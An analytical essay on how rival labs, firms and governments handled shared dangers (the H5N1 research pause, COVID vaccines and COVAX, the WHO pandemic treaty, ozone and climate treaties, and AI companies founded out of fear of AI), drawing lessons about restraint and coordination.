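In late 2011, an American advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that could help someone misuse the research. On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* a 60-day halt to all experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The 39 signers were competing for the same discoveries, and they included Kawaoka, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Hualan Chen of the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China.

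According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), the researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of their research, and assured the public that they had minimized the risk of an escape. They did not say they were afraid. They gave up months of work because other people were alarmed, and perhaps because they expected governments to step in if they didn't.

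CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, praised the pause but thought 60 days was too short to work out an international plan. The pause ended up lasting a year, during which the board changed its mind and both journals published the ferret studies in full. Fouchier and Kawaoka therefore delayed their next experiments without losing credit for the first ones.

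In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They admitted that the work carried risks, but argued that H5N1 was still evolving in nature and might become transmissible between mammals on its own, so holding back left the world less prepared. The researchers and their critics both feared a flu pandemic but disagreed about whether restraint made one less likely. The researchers still told scientists in countries that had not yet set rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

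The pause included no way to verify that labs were complying. In May 2013, a team at Chen's institute reported that it had combined H5N1 with the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and that some of the hybrids spread between guinea pigs. According to CIDRAP, the team said it had finished the experiments before the pause began. That may well be true, but outsiders had no way to check.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the American rules that followed. From February 2013, the health department required a special review before funding experiments like the ferret studies. In 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the government stopped funding work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The health department lifted its part of that pause in December 2017 and introduced a broader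 review.

Only four proposals went through the new review in seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such enhanced pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most of the work was not being reviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

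COVID-19 led to stricter rules because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Epstein writes that there is still no definitive evidence either way, but the White House endorsed the laboratory theory in April 2025. The following month, it ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The order came a day before an earlier, milder policy was due to take effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

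The detailed ban followed in July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that potentially dangerous projects would stay paused until the agency had written its own rules. The ban works by withholding federal money, so it can't stop a company or a foreign government from paying for the same experiments.

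### The race to develop vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Rivals raced to develop vaccines and then to buy them, and the two races affected the shared danger very differently.

The race to develop COVID-19 vaccines reduced the danger from the pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and less than eleven months later Britain authorized the first vaccine to have passed a large trial. Each additional team made it more likely that at least one would succeed, and a country whose own vaccine failed could still use a rival's. A vaccine company that held back would have prolonged the pandemic, whereas holding back in AI might make a disaster less likely.

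Haste could still have done harm if companies had skimped on testing. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020 before completing large trials, and President Trump was hoping for an American one before the November election. In September, nine competing companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They shared a risk, since one harmful vaccine could have turned the public against all of them. But they gave up little by making the promise, because American regulators were going to demand such trials anyway.

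Some companies also helped make their rivals' vaccines. Merck abandoned its own vaccines in January 2021 and agreed in March to manufacture Johnson & Johnson's. Sanofi, whose vaccine was running late, agreed to bottle the one from Pfizer and BioNTech. Merck and Sanofi had fallen behind and had spare capacity, and governments were willing to pay for far more doses than the leading companies could produce. Competition law was also less of an obstacle than usual. In July 2020, the US Justice Department had cleared six makers of antibody treatments to share information about manufacturing, provided they did not share information about prices.

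The leading companies were less willing to cooperate when doing so might have created new competitors. Moderna and Pfizer declined to share their technology with a WHO-backed center in South Africa that was trying to make similar vaccines.

### The race to buy them

While factories were running at full capacity, each dose one country bought meant a longer wait for another. The race to buy also had a shared benefit, since early orders helped pay for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But some governments ordered far more than they needed. In *Public Health and Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of drug companies' role in vaccine sharing, one interviewee said certain countries had secured enough doses to vaccinate their populations three times over.

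By April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had also restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods. In March 2021, Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia, and India halted most vaccine exports as infections began to surge.

COVAX, which WHO and two vaccine organizations launched in 2020, was supposed to make this race unnecessary. Countries would pool their orders, and COVAX would distribute the vaccines fairly. Gavi (2023), which helped run it, reports that 190 economies had joined by the end of 2020. But members could still buy directly from manufacturers, and COVAX started with no cash to sign early contracts. By the time it had raised enough, wealthy countries had bought much of the early supply.

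This was close to a prisoner's dilemma, because buying directly got a rich country's own citizens vaccinated sooner whatever other countries did.

COVAX also expected one Indian manufacturer to provide nearly three-quarters of its initial supply. India's export ban left COVAX 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*.

COVAX originally planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Paton (2021), in *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*, reported that in June COVAX still expected to have 1.9 billion, but by September it had cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng (2022), in *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*, put deliveries in 2021 at 910 million. The other counts in the table come from The Conversation, *International Efforts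 and Next Steps to Advance COVID-19 Vaccines Research and Production*, *COVID-19 Vaccines* and Gavi.

| Date | Doses COVAX had delivered | Share of the 2 billion planned for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2021 | 280.5 million | 14 percent |
| November 26, 2021 | 537 million | 27 percent |
| December 31, 2021 | 910 million | 46 percent |
| January 15, 2022 | 1 billion | 50 percent |
| October 2, 2023 | 1.97 billion | 99 percent |

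COVAX therefore delivered nearly everything it had planned, but almost two years late. At the end of 2021, only 8.5 percent of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with more than three-quarters in high-income and upper-middle-income countries. COVAX still supplied 74 percent of the doses that low-income countries received during the pandemic, and Gavi credits it with preventing 2.7 million deaths.

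Donations made up 60 percent of the doses COVAX delivered in 2021, and most donors were slow to keep their promises. By the end of the year, the United States had delivered 43 percent of the doses it had pledged, France 37 percent, Canada 31 percent and Britain 22 percent. Only Belgium, Denmark and Sweden had delivered all they had pledged. More than half of the donated doses arrived in the last six weeks of the year, and many were close to expiring.

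Gavi and its partners had argued from the start that "no one is safe until everyone is safe," but governments acted as if they could protect their own citizens separately. They were partly right, because vaccines greatly reduced deaths in the countries that had them. The wealthy players in Malthouse and colleagues' experiment made a similar choice.

The timing of the donations suggests that fear for their own citizens was an important reason rich countries held on to vaccines. Governments shared least when concern about the virus was highest, and large donations began only in the second half of 2021, after most donors had met their own adults' demand for two doses.

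### Samples in exchange for vaccines

WHO's member states agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it doesn't bind anyone yet. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and 60 of them must then ratify it.

The annex concerns an old grievance. Companies need samples of a pathogen or its genetic sequence to make a vaccine, and these often come from poor countries that can't afford to buy the vaccine. Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company was using one of them to develop a vaccine. Under the new agreement, countries would share samples and sequences quickly. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments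 available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

The difficulty is that a country has to share its virus samples first, after which it has nothing left to bargain with and must trust others to send the vaccine. Henry Wallace objected to the order of steps in the Baruch Plan for a similar reason.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals for the annex. Under the African countries' plan, the countries that provide samples and data would keep control of them, and users would have to accept binding obligations early on. The European Union's plan would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible terms of access.

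More than 80 countries, many of them African, have submitted draft contracts that would oblige companies to share the benefits from the outset. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that applying such contracts to all users from the earliest stages of research could slow the research, burden small companies and lead people to avoid the system. Both sides have a point, since a promise to share does little good if companies can escape it, but the system can't produce vaccines to share if scientists avoid it.

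The negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them until May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). By mid-November they had held nine rounds of talks without agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, who co-chairs the talks, reported considerable progress, and more rounds are due between January and March.

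The United States is the most important country to stay out of the agreement. Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and American negotiators left the talks. When a committee voted on the agreement that May, eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy and Israel, but none voted against it.

### Why such a large disaster led to so small an agreement

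Fading attention is the most common explanation, and spending on preparedness supports it. Just before the pandemic, Congress set the main federal grant that helps American states and cities prepare for health emergencies at $675 million for fiscal year 2020. By 2024 it was $735 million, about a tenth less after inflation. It had been over $900 million in 2002, after anthrax letters killed five people. Congress did spend far more on temporary COVID-19 measures, but it did not approve President Biden's 2022 request for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics.

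International funding rose but remained small. In 2019, donors spent less than $400 million on helping poorer countries prepare for pandemics, under 1 percent of all health aid. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year from international sources. A new Pandemic Fund raised about $2 billion in its first two years.

Attention to the negotiations may also be fading. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (September 2026), one of the agreement's architects warned that delay is dangerous. But fading attention can't explain why rich countries shared so few vaccines in early 2021, when the pandemic dominated public attention. The dispute over samples and vaccines also began before COVID-19. More attention would probably have brought in more money, but it wouldn't have resolved the negotiators' disagreement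 over terms.

Domestic politics explains the American absence better than it explains the unfinished annex. In several countries, opponents claimed that the treaty would let WHO impose lockdowns or vaccinations, and the negotiators added a clause stating that it gives WHO no such power. The American withdrawal is a serious loss because the United States has some of the world's most important vaccine makers. But the remaining countries all say they want the annex, and they have been unable to agree on it among themselves.

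Countries are divided mainly over who pays and whom to trust. The two issues are hard to separate, since poorer countries want binding contracts largely because they doubt they would get vaccines otherwise. COVAX gave them good reason for doubt. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of mostly developing countries, said in November that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic. Pakistan argued that countries would share quickly if they could "see what comes back."

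An earlier agreement suggests that contracts can overcome this mistrust when each side has to give up only a limited amount. In 2011, WHO's members settled the quarrel that Indonesia had started by adopting a framework for sharing pandemic flu viruses. Vaccine makers have since signed contracts with WHO that reserve about a tenth of their future pandemic flu vaccine for it. The most recent pandemic before the framework, the 2009 flu, had been far milder than COVID-19. But the framework covered only influenza and a few manufacturers, so it was easier to work out what each side would give up.

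High stakes can be a reason to negotiate more slowly. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported after the September 2026 round that the mood was calm and that delegations saw no need to rush, "given the stakes involved."

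## Ozone and climate: chemical makers, oil companies and treaties

The governments still arguing over virus samples all belong to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended nearly all use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Almost all of them have also joined climate change treaties, which have achieved much less. Competing companies learned of both dangers early, so comparing the two cases helps separate the effect of awareness from the effects of prices, rules and rivals.

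### From a theory to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and harms crops. CFCs spread around the planet wherever people release them, so all countries would share the harm.

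The American company DuPont had over half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat", helped pay for research, and asked Congress to hold off for two or three years. It also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

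DuPont's customers moved sooner. In 1975, Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays. Other brands followed, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but most European governments did not. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, and DuPont learned that restraint loses business when rivals don't share it.

Alarm over ozone then subsided. In 1982 and 1983, the US National Academy of Sciences forecast an eventual ozone loss of 2 to 4 percent, well below earlier estimates. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes.

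In May 1985, British scientists reported a huge loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had predicted a loss like this, and it took two years to prove that CFCs were the cause, but the discovery frightened people far more than earlier forecasts of ozone depletion had. In September 1986, DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFC production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production by the end of the century. In March 1988, an international panel found that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

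### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont attributed its decision to the science, and the timing in 1988 supports this. On March 4, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", a statement reprinted in the campaign paper *Du Pont*. The panel reported on March 15, and DuPont announced its decision on March 24. A company official later testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

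Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont made its real decision in 1986. That June, two of its scientists put the growing production figures into standard models and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. One of them, Joe Steed, also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would keep chlorine from accumulating. Another ban that applied only to Americans would give European companies more customers, whereas a treaty would bind everyone. DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from it.

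DuPont also stood to make money. CFCs had become a low-profit commodity, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few competitors had the skill to make them. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had patented a process for the leading substitute, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), in 1980. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), said the industry backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs. DuPont officials denied patents had influenced them.

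Profit alone doesn't explain the timing, though. DuPont already knew about the main substitute when it cut research funding and resisted regulation in the early 1980s. Customers would not pay several times as much for it while CFCs were legal. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and the substitutes gave DuPont a way to gain from it. Fear of a catastrophe therefore seems to have influenced the company mainly through voters and regulators.

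DuPont's sacrifice was modest. It went on making CFCs while it introduced substitutes (Smith 1998). In January 1990, it testified that ending production by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy group's database. The next year, it urged the EPA to speed up the timetable.

European producers at first suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes and wanted a treaty to profit from it. But by 1988 everyone expected CFCs to disappear, so competition was pushing companies to be the first to give them up. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs argued that if the company didn't announce its exit, other producers would announce theirs first.

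### Why countries joined

A country that stayed out of the treaty would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, and factories might move there to escape the limits. The negotiators removed much of the temptation to stay out by restricting trade. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Each new member left outsiders with fewer trading partners, which made joining more attractive. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the restrictions, since these kept out cheap competitors.

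The restrictions put less pressure on China and India, which could make CFCs for their own large populations. Developing countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing quickly, and they objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990, rich countries set up a fund to cover the extra cost of switching from CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

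Scientists can check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

The original deal was too weak to save the ozone layer. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and credits the revisions that followed. The treaty made these easier by letting a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, although members have always agreed without a vote. By 2010, the treaty had ended almost 95 percent of CFC use, according to *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010). Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

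### What the oil companies knew

Exxon's scientists understood global warming about as well as anyone in the late 1970s and 1980s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected all 16 temperature projections they could find in the company's internal memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had produced 12 of them, usually with outside colleagues.

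Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the warming that followed by no more than the statistical uncertainty. Ten of the 16 projections (63 percent) were accurate, or ten of 12 (83 percent) if each graph or table is counted only once. On average, the scientists predicted warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which matches the projections of independent researchers.

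The study also gave each projection a skill score, where 100 percent means a perfect forecast and zero means a forecast no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67 to 75 percent, depending on the method and on whether the average includes projections borrowed from outsiders. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66 percent.

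One of the projections circulated widely among Exxon's managers in a confidential 1982 briefing. The company's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures.

Supran and Oreskes have advised on some lawsuits against oil companies, but other researchers can check their calculations against the documents. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so not all of the work was secret. A person can accept a forecast of warming without expecting a catastrophe, but Exxon's scientists had been warning executives about "potentially catastrophic" warming since at least 1977. The main American oil trade association had known of the possibility since the 1950s, the French company Total since the 1970s and Shell since the 1980s.

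None of these companies limited production because of what it knew. In 1989, Exxon and other oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions. BP and Shell left the coalition in the late 1990s but kept expanding their oil and gas businesses.

BP moved toward restraint in 2020, when it promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent by 2030. Exxon and Chevron made no such promise, and BP's shares then lagged behind theirs. BP weakened the target to 25 percent in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025 in favor of higher output.

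A prisoner's dilemma could explain why Exxon kept drilling, but not why it helped to fight rules that would have bound its rivals too. Exxon supplies only a few percent of the world's oil, and other producers could have replaced much of what it left in the ground. But a company in that position that fears a shared loss should welcome a rule that binds everyone, as DuPont eventually did. Exxon presumably expected to lose more from lower demand for oil than from a warmer climate, since most of the harm from warming would fall on other people and arrive later.

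Exxon endorsed a carbon tax in 2009. In 2021, activists secretly filmed one of its lobbyists saying that this support was an easy talking point because such a tax would never happen. The chief executive apologized and said the comments did not represent the company's position.

### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases. Its successor, the Paris Agreement of 2015, aims to keep warming well below 2°C and calls for efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The emissions figures in the table come from UNEP, as reported in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

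| | Kyoto | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cut | Industrial countries, by about 5 percent on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | Every country sets its own target |
| Penalty for missing a target | Make up the shortfall, plus 30 percent, in the next period | None |
| Growth in global emissions | 1.7 percent a year, 1990–2015 | 0.8 percent a year since 2016 |

A country could easily escape Kyoto's penalty by leaving the treaty or refusing a target for the next period. The United States never ratified the treaty, China and India had no targets, and Canada, which was far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The countries that stayed met their targets, but some did so by buying credits from others, and the collapse of communist industry had already cut emissions in Eastern Europe.

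Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement because it let each decide how much to do. Emissions have grown more slowly since then, though cheaper solar and wind power probably explains much of the slowdown. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes while 124 raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

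UNEP now considers warming of more than 1.5°C unavoidable. In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C, which requires countries to cut emissions 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Their current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. The end-of-century warming projections below come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) and Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

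| UNEP report | If current policies continue | If countries meet their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

Some of the improvement in 2025 came from changes in method. UNEP also estimated that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would cancel about 0.1°C of progress. That withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, and the United States is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*). After their party's victories in the midterm elections, Democratic politicians promised at the November climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, that the country would return "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*).

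The summit ended without its main agreement, which needed the consent of every country. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) blames a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mainly blame the European Union, which had threatened to walk out unless the text called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

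### Whether disasters and warnings change policy

Research gives limited encouragement to climate campaigners who hope that a terrible flood or heat wave will build support for their cause, as the ozone hole did for the Montreal Protocol. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe et al., 2019), a review of 73 papers, found mixed evidence that weather changes people's views. Local heat and extreme events had a weak effect at best.

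Votes on costly measures are more informative than opinions. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) studied California ballot measures in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*. Support for environmental measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in neighborhoods within five kilometers of a recent wildfire. The effect was concentrated in Democratic areas and faded to almost nothing beyond 15 kilometers.

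Politicians show a similar pattern. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini found in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (2019) that members of Congress supported more environmental bills in the year after a hurricane hit their districts. Most of the members who responded already had strong environmental records. Disasters seem to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

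Even that effect is hard to find across countries. Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries over eight years in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*. Countries with more or worse disasters did not improve their disaster policies more than others. This is especially discouraging because countries have more incentive to prepare for disasters than to cut emissions, since a country keeps most of the benefit of a flood wall but shares the benefit of lower emissions with everyone.

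Alarming messages have done little better. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries (*Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, 2024). The one designed to provoke negative emotions such as fear raised willingness to share climate information by about 12 percent, more than any other. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less.

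### Which differences mattered

The ozone treaty also covers two other kinds of chemical, which help show why CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels. Farmers use methyl bromide, which destroys ozone, to kill pests in soil. HFCs, the main replacements for CFCs, don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

| | Danger | Producers | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Ozone loss | A few large companies | Expensive, but a small part of a refrigerator's price | Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 |
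| Methyl bromide | Ozone loss | A few large companies | Costly or less effective for some farmers | Exemptions continued for years after the 2005 deadline |
| HFCs | Warming | A few large companies | Available, often from the same companies | Countries agreed in 2016 to cut use by over 80 percent |
| Carbon dioxide | Warming | Thousands of companies | Long expensive for most uses | Emissions remain near their record |

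Methyl bromide had few producers, and the treaty included trade restrictions and a fund. Yet American strawberry growers and other farmers won exemptions because they disliked the alternatives. In 2005, the United States was allowed to keep using more than a third of its 1991 amount. Gareau concludes that CFCs were a "best-case scenario" for their producers. The methyl bromide delays suggest that awareness and a well-designed treaty were not enough when users disliked the substitutes.

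The HFC deal suggests that an agreement is possible even when the harm is slow and invisible. The US Senate, which never approved Kyoto, approved the HFC deal in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American companies that made the replacements. The deal benefited from three decades of trust in the ozone treaty, so a new treaty might have been harder to secure. The ozone hole helped start the negotiations in the 1980s, but much of the harm to people, such as skin cancer, was also decades away.

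*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, compares American estimates of the two treaties' costs and benefits from the time of each treaty. The EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Restraint was therefore the American government's best choice whatever anyone else did, as it was for the players in the earlier illustration who faced a loss of 150. Kyoto would have cost the country an estimated $325 billion and brought it $12 billion in benefits. American politicians who believed these figures could accept that warming was real and still reject the treaty. Economists have since raised their estimates of climate damage.

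The cost of substitutes also affects enforcement. Countries could refuse to trade CFCs with countries outside the ozone treaty at little cost. Fossil fuels go into almost everything, so an equally strict rule for carbon would block much of world trade. The EU has started with a narrower rule, a charge on the carbon emitted in making imports such as steel and cement, for goods arriving from 2026. Many developing countries objected to it in Antalya. Aid to poorer countries is also on a much larger scale for climate. The ozone fund has spent a few billion dollars in total, while rich countries have promised $300 billion a year for climate by 2035.

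The effect of the number of producers is harder to judge because the chemicals with few producers also had other advantages. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the CFC business, so one large company could shift the whole industry's position by changing its own. No oil company has that much influence, and governments own many of the largest ones.

Substitutes for fossil fuels are becoming cheap too. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, the Global Carbon Project forecasts that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4 percent this year. It attributes the fall partly to the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies, and partly to solar and wind power. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. Manufacturers have developed these technologies mostly to win customers. As with vaccines, their race reduces the danger, in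 this case from climate change, whether or not the manufacturers fear it.

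## AI companies founded out of fear of AI, 2010 to early 2026

Exxon had been in business for about a century when its scientists warned it about the climate, whereas some of the people who gave early warnings about AI went on to start AI companies. Critics say the warnings therefore added competitors to the race.

### How fear helped start four companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis talked mainly about what AI could do for science, so fear was at most a secondary motive. But Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Fear also motivated some investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, invested partly to have some influence over safety, and Elon Musk said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, not to make a profit.

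Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which alarmed people who didn't trust Google. In February 2015, Sam Altman, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, he told Elon Musk in an email that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he suggested starting the project before releasing a letter calling for regulation. These messages became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

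OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in December 2015. Within three months, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that OpenAI would "get whipped" unless it hired the best people in the world. OpenAI had already raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 to keep DeepMind from hiring them away. In another email, quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

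By 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had the same concern about Musk. They told him that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

Then some of OpenAI's staff lost confidence in Altman. Seven of them left and founded Anthropic in 2021, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the founders thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology, though some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

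Musk started xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development. He said in July that he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well.

The private emails are better evidence of fear than the founders' public statements, but Altman was courting a rich donor who was known to fear AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger. The founders also wanted to make discoveries, and many of them later became extremely rich.

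Still, the critics are partly right. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned for years that AI could destroy humanity. In 2023, Altman himself credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with being "critical in the decision to start openai", though Yudkowsky had hoped for neither outcome.

Companies would have raced to build AI even without these founders. Google and Facebook had AI laboratories, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But Google was still withholding its own chatbot from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI therefore probably brought the commercial race forward, although nobody can say by how many years.

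### The argument for joining the race

The founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming anyway, that the risk depended on who built it, and that a company had to be at the frontier to have influence.

Even if powerful AI is coming anyway, its timing matters, because a later arrival leaves more time for safety research. A company that joins the race because it thinks AI is coming anyway may make it arrive sooner and give the next founder a better reason to join. In 2015, very few organizations were openly trying to build AGI. The best counterargument to the claim that joining speeds up AI is that others would soon have tried. In 2017, Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, which several large companies could afford.

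Anthropic had a chance to test this premise in spring 2022, when it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published by Anthropic, explains that the company used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. This was restraint, since Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off the race anyway.

But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out after hearing rumors that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders were trying to release theirs first, and apparently didn't know that Anthropic was holding back. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint does little to slow a rival that can't see it.

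The founders believed that it mattered who built AI, which led each group to distrust the last one. Musk distrusted Hassabis; Brockman and Sutskever distrusted Musk; and Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman. Each group thought AI would be safer under its own control, which is the belief behind the saviour premium.

OpenAI's founders had promised to spread AI widely so that nobody would control it alone, but they were not sure that this plan was safer. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever replied, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing its research was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

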